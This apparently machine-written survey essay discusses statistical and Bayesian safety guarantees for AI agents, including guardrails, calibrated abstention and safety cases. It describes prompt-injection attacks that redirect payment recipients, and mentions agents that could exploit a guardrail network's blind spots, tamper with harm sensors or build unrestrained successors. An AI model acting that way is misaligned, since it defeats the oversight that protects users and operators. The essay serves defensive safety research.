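In one test, a program looked up passages to answer questions from a public data set, and the researchers then made the lookup less reliable. A rule that checked only the final answer accepted a failing run in 31.7 per cent of cases, against a target of 8 per cent, because a fluent answer can rest on the wrong passage. A rule that checked the whole run brought this close to zero, but it intervened in 69 per cent of runs, compared with 45 per cent for the rule that checked only the answer.

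The 8 per cent is a share of all runs, including those the agent hands over, which count as zero risk. In another test, the method intervened in 90 per cent of runs. At that rate, four out of five accepted runs could fail without exceeding the target, although the observed rate was much lower. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the error rate among accepted answers, which is closer to what a user wants to know, but it covers single responses and not whole tasks.

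Opoku and Banahene also extend the guarantee to changing conditions by adding a margin for how much the new runs appear to differ from the old ones. In their simulated test, the median margin was 0.675, while the target was 0.08. They present the margin as a warning that the old data no longer support the threshold, which seems the right use for it.

Rahman and colleagues divide the problem further, into the separate arguments of a tool call, such as the recipient and the body of an email. Outside text may properly influence the body but should never influence the recipient. In their data, about 12 per cent of arguments determine where an action goes. A limit of 1 per cent on errors over all arguments would therefore allow errors in about 8 per cent of those arguments, if all the errors fell there. On one benchmark, a rule that limited only the overall error rate kept it at 2.9 per cent but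 let through every attack on a recipient or account.

The method sets a separate threshold for each type of argument. The suspicion score compares the argument's similarity to outside text with its similarity to the user's request. The table gives averages over six language models from 2024 and 2025.

| Rule | Attacks that succeed (%) | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected (%) | Harmless arguments blocked or changed (%) |
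|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7 | 35.1 | 0 |
| One threshold for all arguments | 6.0 | 27.4 | 16.4 |
| A threshold for each type | 0.0 | 9.9 | 30.6 |

The separate thresholds stopped every attack but also prevented most of the agent's useful work. Restoring a trusted value where one existed, instead of rejecting the call, raised the share of completed tasks from 9.9 to 25.2 per cent. All these figures come from replaying recorded runs, so the agents had no chance to ask the user or try another way.

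Rahman and colleagues tested changed conditions more thoroughly than most researchers. With thresholds fixed in advance, the method stayed within a 2 per cent limit under all eight changes of attack or language model and in all 24 tests with unfamiliar tools. When attackers avoided having their text copied word for word, the researchers had to recalibrate the method on labelled examples of the new attack, and it blocked or changed 84 per cent of harmless arguments.

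The stated rate also depends on how common attacks are. In the test data, 85 to 94 per cent of the relevant arguments were under attack. If attackers targeted only 1 per cent of them, a rule could let every attack through and still meet a 1 per cent limit. The paper avoids this problem in a version of the guarantee that counts only attacked arguments. The researchers had only about 91 examples of passwords and other credentials across all six models, but a 1 per cent limit at 95 per cent confidence needs about 300. They had to pool credentials with other risky arguments, so the guarantee covers only the pool as a whole.

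Other methods decide when to ask by estimating the agent's uncertainty about the user's request. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about the user's goal and has the agent ask only when the answer should reduce the uncertainty and improve its next tool calls. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and requires it to ask a question when the rating is above a threshold. A rating of 0.5 means the request leaves open a choice that the user probably has a preference about, so the ratings are grades rather than probabilities.

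An agent can be sure what a request means and still be unsure whether it has permission to carry it out. A request to delete a colleague's files can be clear even though the agent may have no authority to delete them. The hidden text in the invoice email names an exact account number, so an agent that mistakes the text for part of the request has no reason to ask for clarification.

*Position* (2026) argues that the software directing language models should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning, even if the models themselves are not Bayesian. That software could estimate the probability that a payment is authorised and compare expected losses, as the driver's agent did for route C. Suppose a wrong payment loses 500 dollars and a question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time. The agent should ask whenever the probability that the payment is unauthorised exceeds 0.2 per cent.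 A guard whose probabilities are off by 9 percentage points on average, as in the best result above, can't reliably distinguish 0.1 per cent from 5 per cent. For payments of this size, a fixed rule that the agent always asks before paying a new account would therefore be safer.

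## Can a distribution over constraints serve as a safety guarantee?

A distribution over constraints can serve as a safety guarantee in a limited sense. Several theorems show how to compute an upper limit on the probability of harm from a posterior. A guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action before the agent takes it, can then block any action whose limit is too high. This would let developers make a stronger safety claim than that the agent has behaved well so far. But each theorem has conditions, and the guarantee is worth little if they don't hold where the agent operates.

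### A bound from cautious but plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds of this kind. In the paper, a theory is a full probabilistic description of how the observations arise, and it assigns a probability of harm to every action in every context. Harm can be any yes-or-no event, including violating a safety constraint. The system starts with a prior over a list of theories and updates it by Bayes' rule. The guardrail has to judge each action without knowing which theory is true.

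They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. The highest estimate of harm from any member is always at least as high as the right member's, so it is a safe upper limit. But a large enough committee will always include someone who predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore considers only a set S of theories that are still plausible. A theory belongs to S if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. The bound is

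P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, theory) in S.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds for every action at every time step with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof only has to show that the true theory stays in S. Unlucky data can lower the true theory's posterior probability, but the expected value of 1/P(true theory | data) never rises as data arrive. The probability that a positive quantity with this property ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If the true theory has a prior of 1/4 and δ is 0.05, its posterior probability has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below 0.0125.

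In the three-route example, each of the four candidate constraints had a prior of 1/4. After three trips by B, only two candidates pass the 0.0125 test, "A only" and "both A and C". The second forbids C, so the guardrail blocks it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends averaging the probability of harm over all plausible theories, because choosing one of two equally good explanations would be arbitrary and overconfident. Averaging is less cautious than taking the maximum. Suppose the prior probability that C is off limits had been 0.01. After the three trips it would be about 0.011, so a guardrail that averages and blocks risks above 5 per cent would let the agent take C. The theory that both A and C are off limits would then have a prior of 0.005, so covering it would require α below 0.00025. That theory would easily stay in S, so the cautious guardrail would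 still block C.

If the observations are independent draws from one source, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one. The guardrail can then use a single theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. This simpler bound holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give a number. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns also changes the source of its data, so its observations are no longer independent draws from one source.

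### The price of the bound

Developers don't know which theory is true, so they have to set α for the least probable theory they want the guarantee to cover. On a grid of 81 cells with a uniform prior over constraints, 95 per cent confidence requires α below about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. For every cell without data, S then contains a constraint that forbids it, so the guardrail blocks all of these cells, as an agent would if it obeyed every constraint consistent with the data.

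Bengio, Cohen and colleagues found a similar drawback in a simulation with ten possible actions. The average reward of each action depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, which gave 1,024 equally probable theories. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the episode, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The theorem gives 95 per cent confidence only if α is below 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee if α is 0.001 or above. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 per cent chance of explosion.

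Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was set at a 10 per cent risk per action. Over a 25-step episode, that risk compounds to 93 per cent. To keep the total below 10 per cent, the limit per action would have to be about 0.4 per cent.

If the true theory isn't on the list, the theorem doesn't apply, and the posterior may never settle. One of the paper's examples amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only candidates are a coin biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. If the biased coins land on their favoured side 70 per cent of the time, 30 more heads than tails after 1,000 tosses would be unremarkable for a fair coin, but the posterior odds would be about 100 billion to one in favour of the heads-biased coin. Later tosses will eventually reverse the lead, and the posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one wrong answer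 and in the other.

The bound also requires an exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a rich model of the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, and they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Approximating S is even harder than approximating the posterior.

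### Newer theorems for Bayesian guardrails

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the approximation problem. Its Predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate a posterior over statements in ordinary language. Training never rewards the Predictor for its answers' effects on the world, so that it has no incentive to steer events. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

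A Predictor counts as dangerous if the whole deployment, guardrail included, raises the odds of harm too much. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. The paper argues that both should be small, but accepts that neither can be computed directly in practice. In its example, causing severe harm to 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, and a neural network's errors are rarely independent. A single blind spot, such as one for gradual manipulation, could produce all 10,000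 errors. If one Predictor in a thousand had such a blind spot, R would be at least 0.001.

The theorem measures danger by the posterior rather than by what happens in the world. In the earlier example of a road with a ford, the posterior gave zero probability to the road being off limits, so a Predictor that matched it and sent cars into the ford would count as safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state this limit, and exclude misuse and honest mistakes due to too little data.

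They also have to assume, or check separately, that many acceptable releases don't add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose each release is allowed to raise the odds of harm by up to 10 per cent. If 100 releases all came close to that limit and their effects multiplied, the odds would grow almost 14,000-fold, from one in a million to about 1.4 per cent.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) relies on a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, when the agent does not know enough. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, a new course of action offers little gain and risks a large loss. If the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to the mentor. With L at 999, this happens whenever the agent assigns a probability of at least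 0.2 per cent to receiving −L from then on.

If L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to do something that a sufficiently short program can recognise. If driving down route C is one of these things, the agent won't do it until a mentor has. Nobody has to work out whether C is off limits, but the agent will also avoid a harmless new road. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the program that recognises the event, and it depends on a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

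The prior in the safety theorem covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Assuming that it includes the true environment is therefore a much weaker assumption than assuming that a short list of constraints includes the true constraint. However, with a prior this broad, no computer can run the agent exactly. The mentors also have to be safe themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

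*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail algorithm can block all dangerous programs and nothing else, if danger depends on what a program does and some programs are dangerous while others aren't. An algorithm can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones.

### Doubt about the model itself

A theorem of this kind gives the probability of harm if its assumptions hold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that they don't. If X is the harmful event and A means that the argument is sound, then

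P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a model implies a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is wrong. In the worst case, a violation is certain if the model is wrong, so the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.1 + 5, or about 5.1 per cent. The table gives the overall chance for less extreme cases and for a model that implies a much smaller risk.

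| Chance of a violation if the model is wrong (%) | Overall chance if the model implies 0.1% (%) | Overall chance if the model implies 0.001% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

In the last two rows, cutting the model's stated risk to a hundredth hardly changes the overall chance of harm. Developers in that position would gain more from testing the model's assumptions than from tightening the bound. The oracle bound can also fail, with probability δ. If the limit is 0.1 per cent per action, δ is 1 per cent and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is wrong, the chance of harm from one action could be about 6 per cent.

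If the model is wrong, the true risk could also be lower than stated, for example because the learned constraint is too strict. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Their argument is convincing for a risk of one in a billion, but less so for a risk of 10 per cent.

The 5 per cent is a guess, but developers can estimate it in parts. Ord and colleagues distinguish the general theory behind an argument, the specific model and the calculations. For a learned constraint, the theory might be that drivers are noisily rational, the model would include the assumed reward and the list of candidate constraints, and the calculations would be those the sampler performs. If the theory is adequate with probability 0.99, the model with 0.97 and the calculations with 0.99, the argument has a 4.9 per cent chance of being flawed.

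Calculation errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives were at stake.

A second safety argument helps if it can't fail for the same reasons as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 per cent. If one sound argument is enough to limit the risk to 0.1 per cent, adding the second lowers the worst-case risk from 5.1 to about 0.35 per cent. Two posteriors that assume the same reward are not independent, because a mistake about the reward would undermine both.

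### Guarantees about constraints, policies and harm

A guarantee about the constraint means that the learned limit is at least as strict as the true one. Confidence-aware ICRL is meant to provide this, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will obey the limit. A guarantee about the policy means that the agent stays within whatever limit it has. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines an agent's safe set as the states from which some policy could avoid failure forever. In principle, a guardrail can keep an agent inside this set, but the designers have to specify what counts as a failure. If they leave out the ford, the agent can stay inside the safe set as defined and still drive into the water.

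A guarantee about harm also has to cover events that the constraint doesn't prevent. Suppose there is at most a 2 per cent chance that a learned following distance is too short, the car fails to keep that distance on 0.5 per cent of trips, and cars that keep the true distance still collide on 0.1 per cent of trips. The chance of a collision on a given trip is then at most 2.6 per cent. A developer who quoted only the 0.5 per cent would leave out most of the possible risk.

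The data about harm can be misleading too. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when a system records harm. The data can't distinguish them while the recording system works. If a car's collision sensor fails to record a collision with a cyclist, the data favour the theory about recordings, and the posterior moves away from the true theory. If α is small enough, both theories will very likely stay in S until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt to tamper with it.

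### Safety cases and standards

Safety engineers write down the assumptions behind a claim and plan for their failure. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use under stated conditions. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions. Part of a safety case for a car with a learned following distance might look like this:

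| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Response if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned distance is long enough | Coverage tests on roads with known limits | New roads resemble the tested ones | Use a longer fixed distance |
| The car keeps this distance | Driving trials and a safety filter | The brakes work as they did in the trials | Reduce speed or stop driving |
| Keeping this distance makes collisions rare | Accident records | Traffic resembles the recorded traffic | Suspend the service and revise the constraint |

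The posterior over constraints helps only with the first row, and even there the coverage tests have to show that its probabilities are reliable.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses similar problems. It offers a general argument framework and guidance on hazards that come from inadequate specification or inadequate performance. A learned distance that is too short is a specification problem, and a camera that misjudges the distance is a performance problem.

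ISO's standard has separate clauses on the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, the recommendation for release, and activities during operation, which include observation and a process for resolving problems. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, developers need to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. The 2022 edition of the ISO standard is still current, and its planned replacement was still a working draft in July 2026. Two related standards are UL 4600, on the evaluation of autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

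A posterior can rank only the scenarios its model includes, so it can't give a probability for one that nobody thought of. Trials provide separate evidence, because the 3/n bound also applies to hazards that nobody listed, as long as conditions stay the same.

The stated operating conditions might be dry roads, daylight and an open route B. Each condition needs a sensor or a person to detect when it no longer holds. If route B closes, for example, the car should hand over to a human driver or wait, because the evidence for its learned constraint doesn't cover that situation.

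Independent safeguards limit the damage when the learned constraint is wrong. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that guardrails that depend on language models can make unsafe actions less likely but can't guarantee that they never happen. It recommends symbolic guardrails, which enforce explicit rules. For the invoice agent, a rule in the payment system could cap transfers to new accounts at 100 dollars a day. The cap would hold even if the agent were certain that a fraudulent payment was genuine. Such a rule protects only against the losses it was written for. The paper also says it is unclear whether existing symbolic guardrails cover the needs of practical deployments.

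Monitoring after release can show that the model is wrong. Suppose a model implies one violation per 1,000 trips, but the first 100 trips contain three. Under the model, the probability of exactly three is about 0.015 per cent. If the developers initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the model was wrong, and a wrong model would mean violations on 5 per cent of trips, the three violations raise that chance to 98 per cent. They should then withdraw the agent. Updating the posterior within the same model wouldn't be enough, because the evidence is against the model itself.

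### Deployment claims that a conditional bound can support

Supporters of these methods can reply that a conditional bound is better than none. Every decision to deploy an agent rests on assumptions, and a theorem makes some of them explicit, so engineers can test and monitor them and compare two agents under the same ones. This is a good reply as long as the bound adds to the existing safeguards. If human supervision keeps the risk at 1 per cent and developers remove the supervision because a model gives a bound of 0.1 per cent, a 5 per cent chance that the model is wrong means the risk could rise to 5.1 per cent.

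A bound is more reliable as a reason to hold an agent back than as a reason to release it. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.514 that C is off limits, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is wrong. The probability could then be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.538, and the agent should stay off C anywhere in that range if a violation would be serious. But with the same doubt about the model, a risk stated as 0.1 per cent could be about fifty times as high.

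Such a bound could support the trial of a slow indoor delivery robot. The developers might claim with 95 per cent confidence that, in a mapped building, each permitted movement has at most a 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden area. They would have to add that the claim assumes the listed constraint shapes include the true one and the computed posterior is accurate enough. With a bumper, a low speed limit and someone nearby to stop the robot, a wrong assumption would probably do little harm.

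The same bound couldn't show that a car will seriously injure someone on fewer than one trip in a million. For that, the probability that the model is wrong, multiplied by the chance of serious injury if it is wrong, would also have to be below one in a million. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of serious injury in that case would have to be below one in 50,000 per trip. The developers would need evidence for that figure from outside the model.
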